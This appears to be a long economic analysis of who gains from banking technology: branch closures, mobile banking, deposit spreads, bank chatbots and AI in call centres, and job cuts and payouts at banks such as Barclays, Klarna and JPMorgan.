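In May 2025, tellers' median pay was $43,030, 16% below the $50,980 median for all workers. Fewer than one teller in ten earned that much. Customer service representatives earned slightly more than tellers, at $44,770. Loan officers earned $76,690, but they usually need a degree.

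Only 4% of tellers go on to better-paid roles such as loan officer, and 83% have no bachelor's degree, according to Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, an analysis for the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Advertisements for teller jobs fell by almost two-thirds between 2010 and 2024. Banks increasingly advertise instead for "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who sell products and help customers with the app. These jobs paid nearly $70,000 when they first appeared in the early 2010s and pay about $52,000 now.

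That drop may not mean that individual bankers took pay cuts. Banks may have first given the titles to a few senior salespeople and later to staff who would once have been tellers. Either way, the new positions pay less than they seemed likely to, and the tellers who lost their jobs did not necessarily get those positions.

### Oks's explanation and its critics

Oks, whom The Algorithmic Bridge identifies as a researcher at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in his March 2026 essay that a machine that does most of a job rarely replaces the worker if everything around the job stays the same. Banks had designed branches around tellers at a counter, and the tellers kept the work that cash machines could not do. Smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch, so the tasks that had kept tellers busy there no longer needed doing.

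Teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, so the recession doesn't explain the later fall in teller jobs. The number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009. Bank of America, whose chief executive called the iPhone a "game changer", closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025 and cut its staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018.

Oks applies the same reasoning to AI. He expects companies that slot AI systems into existing jobs to see disappointing productivity gains and shed few workers. The large job losses would come once companies organise themselves around AI, with the fully automated firm as the extreme case.

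The distinction is useful, but phones probably explain less of the fall in teller jobs than Oks suggests. The number of full-time tellers began to fall soon after 2010, but in 2013 only 6% of Americans used mobile banking as their main way of reaching their accounts, according to FDIC survey data in *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022). By 2019 the share was 36%, so mobile banking fits the later part of the decline much better than the beginning.

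Low interest rates are another possible cause of the early closures. Banks cannot easily pay savers negative interest, so when the Federal Reserve held its rate near zero after the financial crisis, the gap between that rate and deposit rates shrank. This reduced the earnings of branches that existed mainly to collect cheap deposits. Narayanan and colleagues cite recent research that makes this argument.

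One of Oks's readers asked why the change came with the iPhone and not the home computer, since many Americans were already banking online by 2005. Mobile check deposit is probably part of the answer. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that the vertical axis of Oks's graph doesn't start at zero, which makes a fall of about half look like a near-disappearance. The Bank of America figures also cover all of the bank's staff, including people who had nothing to do with branches.

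### How many closures came from phones

Jiang and colleagues used the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough to make phones a real alternative for browsing the web, to measure the effect of phones on bank branches. Coverage in the United States rose from about 4% in 2007 to 86% in 2018, but it reached some counties years before others. They compared the change in branch numbers as 3G arrived in a county with the change in other counties of the same state in the same year. Branch numbers had not been falling unusually fast in these counties before 3G arrived.

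Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage reduced the number of branches by 1.4%, and closures were more than twice as common in counties with younger populations. Branch numbers fell by 9% over the period, so Jiang and colleagues attribute 15.6% of the decline to 3G. But coverage rose by only 82 percentage points, which lowers the share to about 13%.

This estimate could be too low, because phone companies tended to build 3G first in affluent places, where people also valued branches. Jiang and colleagues therefore used lightning, which damages network equipment and makes it costlier to maintain. 3G spread more slowly in counties with frequent storms, and lightning is unlikely to affect banks in other ways. They estimated that full 3G coverage reduced branches by 27.6%.

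That figure is too large to apply to the whole country. Coverage rose by 82 percentage points, so 3G would have removed about 23% of branches, but the actual fall was 9%. The estimate also rests on small differences between counties, because lightning slowed the spread of 3G by only about 3.5% over twelve years. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the estimate applies to remote places where banks face little competition.

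The county comparison also misses changes that phones caused everywhere at once. A bank that builds an app for all its customers may redesign its whole branch network, including in counties where 3G came late. The true share is therefore probably above 13%, but nobody has measured it precisely.

### Which branches banks close

Narayanan and colleagues asked which of its branches a bank chooses to close. They concluded that the value of cheap deposits matters most.

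The size of the deposit spread depends on how far a bank's own rate follows the market, a figure that economists call the deposit beta (β). If the market rate is *r*, the spread is roughly:

spread = (1 − β) × *r*

When the market rate is 4%, a bank with a β of 0.3 pays its savers 1.2% and keeps a spread of 2.8 points. A bank with a β of 0.6 pays 2.4% and keeps 1.6 points.

Suppose a branch holds $50 million of deposits and costs $700,000 a year to run. If the bank closes the branch, it saves the $700,000 but loses the spread on whatever deposits leave. The table shows that yearly loss.

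| Local savers | If 60% of deposits leave | If 30% of deposits leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely react to interest rates (β = 0.3) | $840,000 | $420,000 |
| Move money for a better rate (β = 0.6) | $480,000 | $240,000 |

Closing a branch costs the bank more than it saves only in the top left case. Phones move branches out of that case by making it easier for customers to shift money for a better rate, which raises β, and by making a nearby branch matter less, so fewer customers leave when it closes.

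Banks don't publish the profit on each branch's deposits, so Narayanan and colleagues estimated it. They first worked out how much each bank's deposit costs moved with market rates (β) over three interest-rate cycles. They then related β to the age, income, education and stock ownership of people near the bank's branches, and used that relationship to predict β for every zip code. Finally, they compared branches of the same bank in the same year, so that differences in banks' investment in their apps could not explain the result.

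In the most recent period, banks closed about 5% of branches a year in the areas most sensitive to interest rates, compared with less than 2% in less sensitive ones. The gap was smaller before the financial crisis, and wider at large banks than at small ones. In slides for a talk, Strahan (2025) estimates that the effect of a typical difference in sensitivity between areas equals about a quarter of the fall in branches during the pandemic.

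Because the measure comes entirely from local demographics, it is hard to know what it captures. Educated, higher-income people seek out higher interest rates, but they also visit branches less, as Narayanan and colleagues confirmed with mobile phone location data. Adding branch visits to the model weakened the effect of deposit value only slightly. Still, the statistics cannot fully separate deposit value from branch visits, because both come from the same characteristics of the same people.

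Local growth in mortgages and small-business loans did not reliably predict where banks opened or closed branches. Jiang and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a model of the whole market. In their account, young borrowers became happy to get a loan without visiting a branch. This made branches less worthwhile, so banks closed them, which hurt older savers who used them. Both findings could be right. If borrowers everywhere stopped needing a branch, banks would have less reason to keep one in any town, and differences in loan growth between towns would not reveal this.

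Closures in the United States have therefore hit places with educated, financially confident residents hardest, contrary to what the phrase "left behind" suggests. Less mobile savers are more likely to keep their branch, but they get a lower interest rate in exchange. In Britain, by contrast, a 2008 study of the Welsh valleys cited in *Cashing Out* (2022) found closures disproportionately in poorer areas. Mergers and financial reforms drove many of those closures, and banks had built their networks for local economies that later declined. *Cashing Out* reports around 55 closures a month in Britain since 2015.

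### What younger and older customers gained or lost

Jiang and colleagues found that when 3G arrived, banks changed their prices in opposite directions, depending on how many branches they had per million dollars of deposits in 2007. The quarter with the fewest, including ING and Discover, cut their deposit spread by 1.9 hundredths of a percentage point, so they paid savers slightly more. The others raised theirs by 1.6 hundredths. Loan rates diverged in the same way, although the banks with more branches per dollar of deposits may have been lending to riskier borrowers.

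These changes are tiny. On a $5,000 balance, a saver at the first kind of bank gained 95 cents a year, and a saver at the second lost 80 cents. The lightning method gives a larger gap, about $10 a year, between a typical bank and one that relied noticeably more on branches.

The effects on access look more serious. Jiang and colleagues used FDIC surveys to see who had no bank account or had turned to services such as check cashers and payday lenders in the previous year.

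| Change in the share without an account or using such services, after full 3G coverage | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All households | −24.9% | +12.6% |
| Household income under $30,000 | −44.8% | +31.4% |

The older group starts at age 45, so it includes many people who are comfortable with a phone, and the effect on pensioners could be stronger. But most of the increase probably came from people who kept an account and also used other services. In the model that Jiang and colleagues built to value these changes, the share of older households with no account rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

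In that model, younger depositors gained 0.95 cents for every dollar saved, and older depositors lost 7 cents. On a $5,000 balance, a younger depositor would gain about $48 and an older one would lose $350. The older depositor's loss comes mostly from branch closures, not from the change in rates. It is larger than the roughly $200 a year difference between an average savings account and a high-yield one.

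The model probably overstates the harm to older savers. It estimates the value of a branch from how much interest people would give up to have one. Older savers respond little to interest rates, so the model implies that they would pay a great deal for anything else they care about. But some of them may not know what other banks pay. The finding that they lost is more reliable than the estimated size of the loss, and it also appears in the final version, *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2026).

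The two versions suggest different remedies. In the earlier one, a cap on closures helped older depositors and raised consumer surplus overall, even though banks raised prices to pay for the extra branches. The final version favours subsidies that help older savers start using digital services, and finds that these can reduce the gap cost-effectively. A subsidy would keep the savings from closures, which a cap gives up, but it works only for people who are able and willing to use the app.

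### Who gets better savings rates

Using a mobile app doesn't by itself get a customer a better rate. Many large banks quote the same deposit rate across a wide region, so a customer who does everything on her phone earns the same interest as her neighbour who queues at the counter. The app is more convenient, but she earns more interest only if she moves her money to a bank that offers higher rates to attract deposits.

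High-rate banks have moved furthest from branches. *Diverging Paths in Banks Business Models* reports an extra 65% cut in their branch numbers since 2009, compared with low-rate banks. They also spend more on technology, and their remaining branches tend to be in counties with younger populations.

Customers need to know about a better deposit rate to benefit from it. Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Transformation of Banking and Social Media Have Significant Implications* describes research on US deposit rates between 2016 and 2019. When the central bank changed its rate, digital banks adjusted their deposit rates more sharply in counties where people used Twitter more. Traditional banks showed no such difference. Online discussion apparently made savers more aware of what they could earn elsewhere, but only digital banks had to respond.

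Competition may still be spreading. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that deposits were worth less to banks when rates rose in 2022–2024 than when they rose in 2016–2019, and that the fall was largest at big banks and in densely populated areas. When deposits lose value because savers demand better rates, money that would have gone to shareholders goes to savers instead.

### Lending after a branch closes

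Banks close branches where business is already weak, so comparing places that lost a branch with places that kept one can mislead. Hoai-Luu Nguyen's *Are Credit Markets Still Local?* (2019) avoids this problem by studying bank mergers. When two banks with branches in the same neighbourhood merge, the new bank often closes one of the branches for reasons that have little to do with the local economy.

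Nguyen found that lending to small businesses fell by about a tenth after a branch closed and stayed lower for up to six years. The effect faded within about six miles of the branch. A small firm without a long financial record to show a lender may depend on a banker who knows its owner, and that relationship can end when the branch closes.

These closures mostly happened before customers could bank by phone. Narayanan and colleagues think that distance matters much less now, because lenders can judge a business from its electronic payments. That may be true of a café whose customers mostly pay by card, but payment records are less likely to help a tradesman whose customers pay in cash. The weak link between lending and closures doesn't show that he can still get a loan after his branch closes.

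### The pensioner who won back the counter

Spanish banks closed branches much faster than American banks did. Spanish banks had about 46,000 branches in 2008 and fewer than half as many by the end of 2021. Many of the remaining branches offered counter service only until about 11 a.m.

Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor from Valencia who has Parkinson's disease, started an online petition asking banks to serve older people in person. His slogan was "Soy mayor, no idiota" ("I'm old, not an idiot"). He gathered more than 600,000 signatures and delivered them to the economy ministry in Madrid in February 2022. Later that month, Spain's banking associations signed an agreement with the government. They promised counter service from at least nine until two, priority for older customers when a branch was busy, a phone line where those customers could reach a person at no extra cost,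 and simpler cash machines and apps.

San Juan's campaign shows that customers can recover some of what they lose when a bank shifts work onto them, at least when the loss is easy to explain and the public sympathizes with the people affected. The banks also had a commercial reason to agree. Older savers who seldom move their money for a better interest rate are the most profitable depositors to keep, and a few more counter hours cost much less than reopening a branch.

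The promises were voluntary and gave customers no legal right to human service. They improved service at the remaining branches but did not reopen closed ones or stop banks from closing more. A pensioner in a village that had already lost its last branch gained little more than the phone line.

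## Chatbots, voice bots and generative AI in bank call centres

The agreement in Spain promised older customers a phone line answered by a person. By then, banks elsewhere were adding software to do part of that person's work, first in typed chats and later on the phone.

### Scripted chatbots

A chatbot is a program that answers customers in conversation. Early chatbots worked much like phone menus. Some offered a list of choices and led the customer down a decision tree. Others looked for keywords in a customer's message, such as "lost card", and sent a reply the bank had written in advance. Capital One launched its text-message assistant, Eno, in 2017, and Bank of America announced Erica in 2018.

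*Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks had a chatbot. More than 98 million people used one in 2022. The CFPB gives this as about 37% of the population, but that figure probably refers to adults, since 98 million was about 29% of the country's 333 million people.

The CFPB also repeated a claim that chatbots save $8 billion a year, or about 70 cents a contact, compared with human agents. This figure is a forecast that the market research firm Juniper Research published in July 2017 of what chatbots would save by 2022. To save $8 billion at 70 cents a contact, chatbots would have to replace more than 11 billion contacts with human agents every year. Erica, the chatbot at one of the largest US banks, had about a billion contacts with customers in its first four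 years.

Many of those billion contacts probably did not replace an agent's work. Nearly 32 million customers had used Erica, about 31 times each. At National Bank, most of customers' online activity was extra, mainly looking at their accounts, and banks built their early chatbots for the same simple requests. If one in ten of Erica's contacts replaced one with an agent, Bank of America saved about $70 million over the four years, not counting what it spent on Erica.

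Scripted chatbots did worst with problems that nobody had written a reply for. The CFPB described customers stuck in "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeated the same unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. One customer with a credit card payment due that day got only circular replies from the card company's assistant and expected a late fee. Another had received a demand for a debt they did not recognise, and the collector's chat kept asking them to log in even though they had no account.

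The CFPB picked these complaints to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it was. It also cited a survey in which 78% of people who used a chatbot then needed a person. If the rate was the same for bank chatbots, only about one contact in five would have saved an agent's time.

A late fee like the one that customer expected goes directly from her to the lender. The CFPB suggested that some companies may prefer automated service because software is less likely than a person to waive a fee or negotiate. For this it cited only a news investigation into rent-setting software, so for banks it is still a suspicion.

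### Customers who did not choose their provider

The CFPB argued that savings are less likely to reach customers when they don't choose the provider. Its main example is the mortgage servicer, a company that collects payments and answers borrowers' questions for the loan's owner. A borrower picks her lender, but the lender can hand the servicing to another company without asking her. If the new servicer replaces its agents with a poor chatbot, she can leave only by paying off or refinancing the loan. The servicer therefore has little reason to share the saving with her or to make sure the chatbot works.

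A milder version of the argument applies to ordinary bank accounts. Most customers learn how good a bank's service is only when something goes wrong, and by then their salary and direct debits are tied to the account. Banks may therefore compete hard on sign-up offers but very little on how quickly someone answers the phone.

The CFPB had no price data to test this, and some of a servicer's saving could still reach borrowers indirectly. Servicers compete for the right to service loans, and one with lower costs can pay more for it. A lender that expects to sell the right for more may then offer new borrowers a slightly lower mortgage rate, but the existing borrowers who deal with the chatbot would not share in that gain.

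### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia declared 45 customer service jobs redundant after it introduced an AI voice bot. According to Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bot triaged calls, finding out what callers wanted and directing them. The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union said instead that calls to customer service staff were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The union already distrusted the bank's reasons for cutting jobs. Earlier that year, it had emerged that the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, months after dismissing hundreds of staff in Australia.

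In August, about three weeks after the announcement, the bank reversed its decision. It said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave. The bank did not say that the bot had failed or that the union was right about call numbers.

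Both claims about the calls could be true, because 2,000 calls a week is a small number for Commonwealth Bank, which had about 2,400 contact centre staff. US bank agents in the Cornell survey handled 79 customers a day, and at that rate five people could handle 2,000 calls a week. If Australian calls took twice as long, it would take ten. A small rise in other calls would have hidden the bot's effect.

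By the same arithmetic, it is hard to see how 2,000 fewer calls could justify cutting 45 jobs. The bank may also have counted time the bot saved on other calls. Forty-five people are just under 2% of 2,400, so saving about five seconds on a call of four and a half minutes would have been enough. But a 2% rise in calls would cancel that saving, and few call centres can forecast traffic so precisely.

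The 45 workers kept their jobs but did not receive a share of any saving. They also had a union to take up their case, which American bank staff did not have when Larry Hunter described their call centres. The victory may not protect the number of jobs for long, because a bank that wants fewer agents can stop replacing those who leave. Annual turnover among US bank agents was about a third in 2003. At that rate, a centre of 2,400 people would lose 45 in about three weeks.

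### Software that advises the agent

A bank can also keep the agent and give her software that suggests what to say. The best evidence on this comes from outside banking. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. A generative AI tool followed each conversation, suggested replies and pointed to useful documents, and the agent could use or ignore its suggestions.

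The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with those who did not have it yet. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30%. The most skilled and experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with the tool who had been there for two months did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

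The newcomers were probably learning from their best colleagues. The company had trained the tool on past conversations, with extra weight on those of its top performers. Customers also treated agents more politely and asked for a manager less often.

Agents, mainly newer ones, were less likely to leave once they had the tool. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on productivity, because a worker leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same person before and after.

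The study did not measure wages over time. The top performers had supplied the examples that made the tool useful, yet they gained the least from it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for such data. Newcomers' pay could rise because they solve more problems an hour, or fall because an employer who can train a replacement in two months has less reason to pay them to stay.

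By a rough calculation, the same saving is large per agent but small per customer. An agent who solves 15% more problems an hour spends 13% less time on each one. Pay and benefits at US bank call centres came to about $2 a call in 2003, so the saving would be 26 cents a call. An agent who takes 79 calls a day for 240 days would save the bank about $4,900 a year, or 13% of her pay and benefits. An active online customer at National Bank spoke to an agent about four times a year, so the saving on her calls would be about $1.10 a year.

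Today's higher wages would raise both figures. But the software company's chats took around 40 minutes, and an agent on a four-minute call has less time to use the suggestions. The bank must also pay for the tool. Even so, customers would hardly notice this saving if the bank passed on all of it, while agents would notice receiving even a small part of it.

### Klarna's savings and its return to hiring

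Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, used AI to replace agents. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. It also said that customers resolved their enquiries in under two minutes instead of eleven, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

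The expected profit is about $57,000 for each agent replaced. According to Klarna, that money was going to shareholders, while customers were getting quicker answers. The fall in repeat enquiries is a better sign of quality than a containment rate, although repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It retreated from AI less than Information Age suggests by listing it among companies that rehired workers after replacing them with AI. In November 2025 Klarna estimated that its AI assistant did the work of 853 agents, more than before, and saved $60 million.

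Klarna is also one of the few companies to say that its staff shared in the gains from AI. It reported that average pay had risen by about 60% since 2022, while its workforce shrank by nearly half. Some of that rise may be rent sharing, but average pay also rises when lower-paid people leave. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's customer service agents, so the figure doesn't cover most of the people whose work the assistant took over.

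### Where Barclays' savings come from

On 22 October 2026 the British bank Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs in 2026, around 5% of its staff. It had already cut 1,000 in the first half of the year. It expects the programme to bring gross savings of more than £1.1 billion in 2027.

Barclays' finance director, Anna Cross, told investors that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that technology inside the centres had made agents more productive (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs*). She said the number of employees per branch had also fallen by about 10%.

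A 10% fall in calls is large for one year, but the figure has the same weakness as a containment rate. Calls fall when the app answers a customer's question, but also when she cannot find the number or gives up. To show how much of the 10% was a gain to customers, Barclays would need to report how many problems they had solved, or how many of them went to a branch instead.

Customer service accounts for a minority of the job cuts. About 60% of the restructuring relates to support functions, and Cross said this includes employing fewer software developers because AI makes the bank's people more productive. If jobs follow the same split, about 2,000 of the 5,000 are in the rest of the bank, including call centres and branches.

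The job cuts also cannot explain most of the £1.1 billion, which works out at £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs, far more than most bank employees cost. At an assumed £70,000 a job, including pensions and taxes, the cuts would save £350 million, about a third of the total. The rest presumably comes from things like old computer systems, buildings and suppliers.

The savings are "gross", meaning Barclays counts them before subtracting pay rises, inflation and new investment. In the third quarter of 2026, its income was £7.4 billion, up 3% from a year earlier, while its costs fell from 63% to 62% of income. Costs therefore rose from about £4.5 billion to about £4.6 billion. This suggests that the savings kept costs roughly level while income grew, and that most of the extra income went into profit.

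### Savings, buybacks and pay

Barclays' pre-tax profit rose by 12% to £2.3 billion, below analysts' forecasts, according to *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (Ingham, 2026). Barclays announced a £500 million share buyback on the same day as the job cuts. In a buyback, a company buys and cancels its own shares, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. Earnings per share rose by 18%, faster than profit, probably partly because of earlier buybacks.

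| Barclays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross savings, 2025 | £700 million |
| Dividends for 2025 | £1.2 billion |
| Buybacks for 2025 | £2.5 billion |
| Gross savings expected, 2027 | more than £1.1 billion |
| Buyback announced with first-quarter results, 2026 | £500 million |
| Buyback announced with third-quarter results, 2026 | £500 million |

The 2025 figures come from StatementDog's transcript of the bank's results call, *Barclays PLC (BCS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and the first-quarter buyback figure comes from Morningstar's *Barclays announces GBP500 million buyback amid "solid" first quarter* (2026).

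Barclays paid its shareholders £3.7 billion for 2025, up from £3 billion for 2024. The £700 million of savings did not necessarily fund this increase, even though the amounts match, because the savings were gross and the bank's profit also depends on trading, loan losses and interest rates. The payments to shareholders were about five times the savings, so most of that money must have come from elsewhere.

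The comparison does show what Barclays does with extra profit. The bank had published its profit targets and a plan for returning money to shareholders, while customers and staff had no comparable claim. They could share in the saving only through better prices or higher pay, which a group-wide income figure cannot show. Barclays' income includes that of a large investment bank, and it can rise because customers borrow more, even if each of them pays a lower rate.

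Gross savings do not include the cost to employees who leave. Sharon Graham, head of the Unite union, said Barclays was using AI "as an excuse" to discard loyal staff and that employers should invest in workers' skills, according to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report.

### How much of the job cutting is due to AI

The bank's chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", but press accounts differ on how much credit he gave it. Norman (2026) reports in *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking's AI job squeeze* that he said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains". In a longer quotation, which Bot Mutiny took from the Guardian, he talked about years of investment in technology and simpler processes, then said that AI had an important role and might have a bigger one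 later. A reporter asked how many of the 5,000 cuts were directly linked to AI, but the Guardian's report contained no number.

If Barclays is mostly benefiting from older technology, its results so far are weak evidence of who gains from generative AI. As recently as May 2026, Venkatakrishnan said he did not yet see AI's fundamental impact.

NatWest, another large British bank, had cut 1,400 jobs by November 2026, 1,000 of them in one quarter. Norman links these cuts to AI in his headline, but about a quarter of them came from the sale of a consultancy business, whose staff may have a new employer. The figures also leave out people who joined NatWest when it bought the wealth manager Evelyn Partners. Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, plans to cut more than 7,000 jobs by 2030 as it uses more AI and automation. These jobs are in corporate functions,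 not customer service.

The reasons employers give for job cuts are weak evidence of what caused them. Employers announced 573,195 job cuts between January and September 2026 and cited AI for 21% of them, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But an employer may cite AI because it sounds better than falling sales, and some of the announced cuts will take years or never happen.

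Expected job cuts from AI have also exceeded reported cuts. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, while the share expecting cuts over the following year had risen to 39%, according to Mawson.

### Jamie Dimon's argument

Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told analysts that "the ultimate beneficiary of AI will be our customers" when they asked about AI and costs on the bank's results call on 14 July 2026 (transcript in Benzinga, *JPMorgan Chase Reports Q2 2026 Results*, 2026).

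His reason was competition. He said all banks would use AI to serve customers better, and smaller banks would be able to buy it from Fiserv and FIS, which supply much of the industry's software. One bank might be ahead for a while, but its rivals would catch up and the benefit would then go to customers. If banks could keep such gains, he said, twenty years of computerisation would have raised JPMorgan's profit margin to 80%. He added that no bank could earn a 50% return on equity and keep growing, because it would eventually be as large as the whole economy.

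This is the same logic as in the four-bank example, and there is good evidence that AI spreads quickly between banks. Kasisto supplied chatbots to both JPMorgan and TD Bank, while Truist built its assistant on an Amazon service and Wells Fargo used Google's. A bank will find it hard to stay ahead when its supplier also serves its competitors. The history of US branching rules also supports Dimon, since most of the savings from deregulation seem to have reached borrowers through lower loan rates. He was speaking to investors who would have preferred to hear that profits would rise, so he had little to gain that day from exaggerating the customers' share.

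### What an 80% margin would show

Dimon's point about margins is weaker than it looks. Suppose a bank with $100 in revenue and $75 in costs, a 25% margin, uses technology to cut its costs to $50 while serving the same customers.

| Who gets the $25 saving | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps all of it | $100 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| Customers get four-fifths | $80 | $50 | $30 | 37.5% |
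| Customers get all of it | $75 | $50 | $25 | 33% |

The margin rises even when customers receive the whole saving, because the same $25 of profit is then a larger share of a smaller revenue. For the margin to have stayed at 25%, the bank would also have had to take on new costs or accept a lower profit.

Banks have taken on new costs. At National Bank, online customers made so many extra enquiries that they became more expensive to serve. Banks also spent more on technology staff and software. Some of this spending gave customers better service, and some became income for employees and suppliers. Banks do not have an 80% margin, so they did not keep all the gains, but this does not establish how much went to customers.

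### What JPMorgan's own results suggest

If competition were already forcing JPMorgan to share its savings, the effect should appear in the deposit spread, the main price most households pay. Jeremy Barnum, the finance chief, said on the same call that consumer deposit rates had followed market rates less closely than the bank's model predicted. He had expected savers to start demanding much better rates by this point in the interest-rate cycle, but they had not.

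This shows that savers were putting less pressure on the bank than its forecasters had expected, though it doesn't refute Dimon, who was talking about the long run. Competition can pass AI's cost savings on to savers only if enough of them are willing to move their money, and the 2026 gap in interest rates between average and high-yield savings accounts suggests that many are not.

JPMorgan's return on tangible equity was 23% in the quarter, which is very high for a bank. This does not prove that the bank is keeping its AI savings. Revenue rose by 27% at the investment bank and by 86% in share trading, but by only 8% at the consumer bank, which earned $5.3 billion of the group's $16.9 billion profit.

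Call-centre savings would be hard to see in accounts this large. Dimon said about 150,000 people work in the bank's operations and call centres. If AI let the bank cut a tenth of those jobs, at an assumed cost of $80,000 each, it would save $1.2 billion a year, about 1% of the $107.5 billion it expected to spend in 2026. The bank raised that forecast by $2.5 billion in a single quarter, mainly because busy markets brought in more business.

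Dimon said that JPMorgan had already cut jobs by 30% or 40% in certain areas and had offered most of the people other jobs. He did not name the areas or say how many people worked there. The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* attributes all of these cuts to AI. Dimon made the remark in an answer about AI, but did not separate its effect from that of other technology. The offers alone do not show whether the new jobs paid as well.

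### The suppliers' share and the banks' own targets

Dimon's argument gives little weight to the companies that sell AI to banks. Barnum warned that spending on generative AI would rise sharply in the second half of 2026, according to a commentary on Webull, a trading platform. PYMNTS's *The Real Bank Earnings Story Was the AI Spending Boom* reports that technology spending was becoming a permanent part of bank budgets, and that most management teams avoided presenting AI as a quick way to cut costs.

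A scripted menu costs a bank almost nothing extra for each additional user, but generative AI needs computing power for every reply, and suppliers often charge by use. Like the $3 fee per account in the four-bank example, a charge that rises with use reduces the saving that competition can turn into lower prices for customers.

Barclays' targets also fit poorly with the idea that customers will end up with the savings. Morningstar reports that the bank wants its return on tangible equity to exceed 12% in 2026 and 14% by 2028. Barclays has told investors to expect both higher returns and lower costs relative to income, which is hard to achieve if competition quickly forces it to pass the savings on to customers. It could still reach the 14% target through growth in lending or investment banking while passing on its service savings in full.

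## Costs, prices, pay and profits across the banking industry

One bank's accounts cannot show whether a saving eventually reaches the public, because rivals may take years to copy the technology and compete away the gain. Industry-wide figures include those later effects, but they also reflect interest rates, loan losses, mergers and changes in the law, which usually affect banks' costs and profits far more than an app or a phone menu does.

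### Freed deposit rates in the 1980s

US savers gained a good deal in the 1980s from the removal of legal caps on deposit interest. Humphrey (1990), in *Cost and Technical Change*, followed 683 large banks, which held about two-thirds of the industry's assets, from 1977 to 1988. In 1977–78, when the market interest rate averaged 6.25%, the banks paid an average of 2.6% on checking accounts, savings accounts and small time deposits. Ten years later the market rate was 6.25% again, but the banks paid 4.2%. The gap between the two rates had shrunk from 3.65 percentage points to 2.05, which was worth $80 a year to someone with $5,000 in the bank.

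After deregulation, banks tried to recover what savers had gained by raising fees for deposit services, cutting branch costs and moving into assets that earned more, according to Humphrey and Pulley's *Banks' Responses to Deregulation* (1997). Large banks relied mainly on changing their prices and their use of staff and buildings, while smaller ones did not. The adjustment took about four years, but returns did not regain their old level until the early 1990s. Bad loans also hurt profits in those years, so the slow recovery doesn't prove that savers kept all their gains.

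The new fees did not always fall on the customers who earned more interest. Someone with $200 in her account gained about $3 a year from the narrower spread, so a fee of more than that would have left her worse off. Banks also tried to charge borrowers more. Consumers and small firms had fewer alternatives than large companies, which could borrow directly from investors through commercial paper, a form of short-term debt that grew from $124 billion in 1980 to $455 billion in 1988.

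Automation probably explains only part of the fall in branch costs. While the law capped interest, banks competed for savers by opening convenient branches. Once they could pay more interest, they had more branches than they needed. Bank of America cut its staff by 34% and its branches by 27%. Across the banks Humphrey studied, inflation-adjusted deposits per branch rose by 27% between 1982 and 1988. Cash machines may have made such cuts easier, but the change in the law gave banks a reason to make them even without automation.

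Banks spent perhaps $20 billion a year on information technology in this period, yet Humphrey estimated that the cost of a given amount of banking rose by 0.8% to 1.4% a year. His main explanation was that banks paid more interest on deposits. Interest is a cost to the bank, so a gain for savers looks like a fall in productivity. Berger and Mester, two Federal Reserve economists, call the rise in deposit rates "primarily a transfer payment from banks to depositors" in *What Explains the Dramatic Changes in Cost and Profit Performance* (1999).

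*The Economic Effects of Technological Progress* (Berger, 2003), a survey of research on banking, suggests that banks may have "given away" the benefits of their cash machines in the 1980s, because stronger competition made them expand their networks at little or no charge to customers. This is plausible, but Berger infers it from weak productivity figures and the increase in competition, without measuring what the machines were worth to customers. The figures would have been equally weak if the machines had saved very little.

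### Rising costs and rising profits in the 1990s

The pattern changed in the 1990s. *Explaining the Dramatic Changes in Performance of U.S. Banks* (Berger and Mester, 2002) found that banks became much worse at controlling costs between 1991 and 1997 but much better at making profits.

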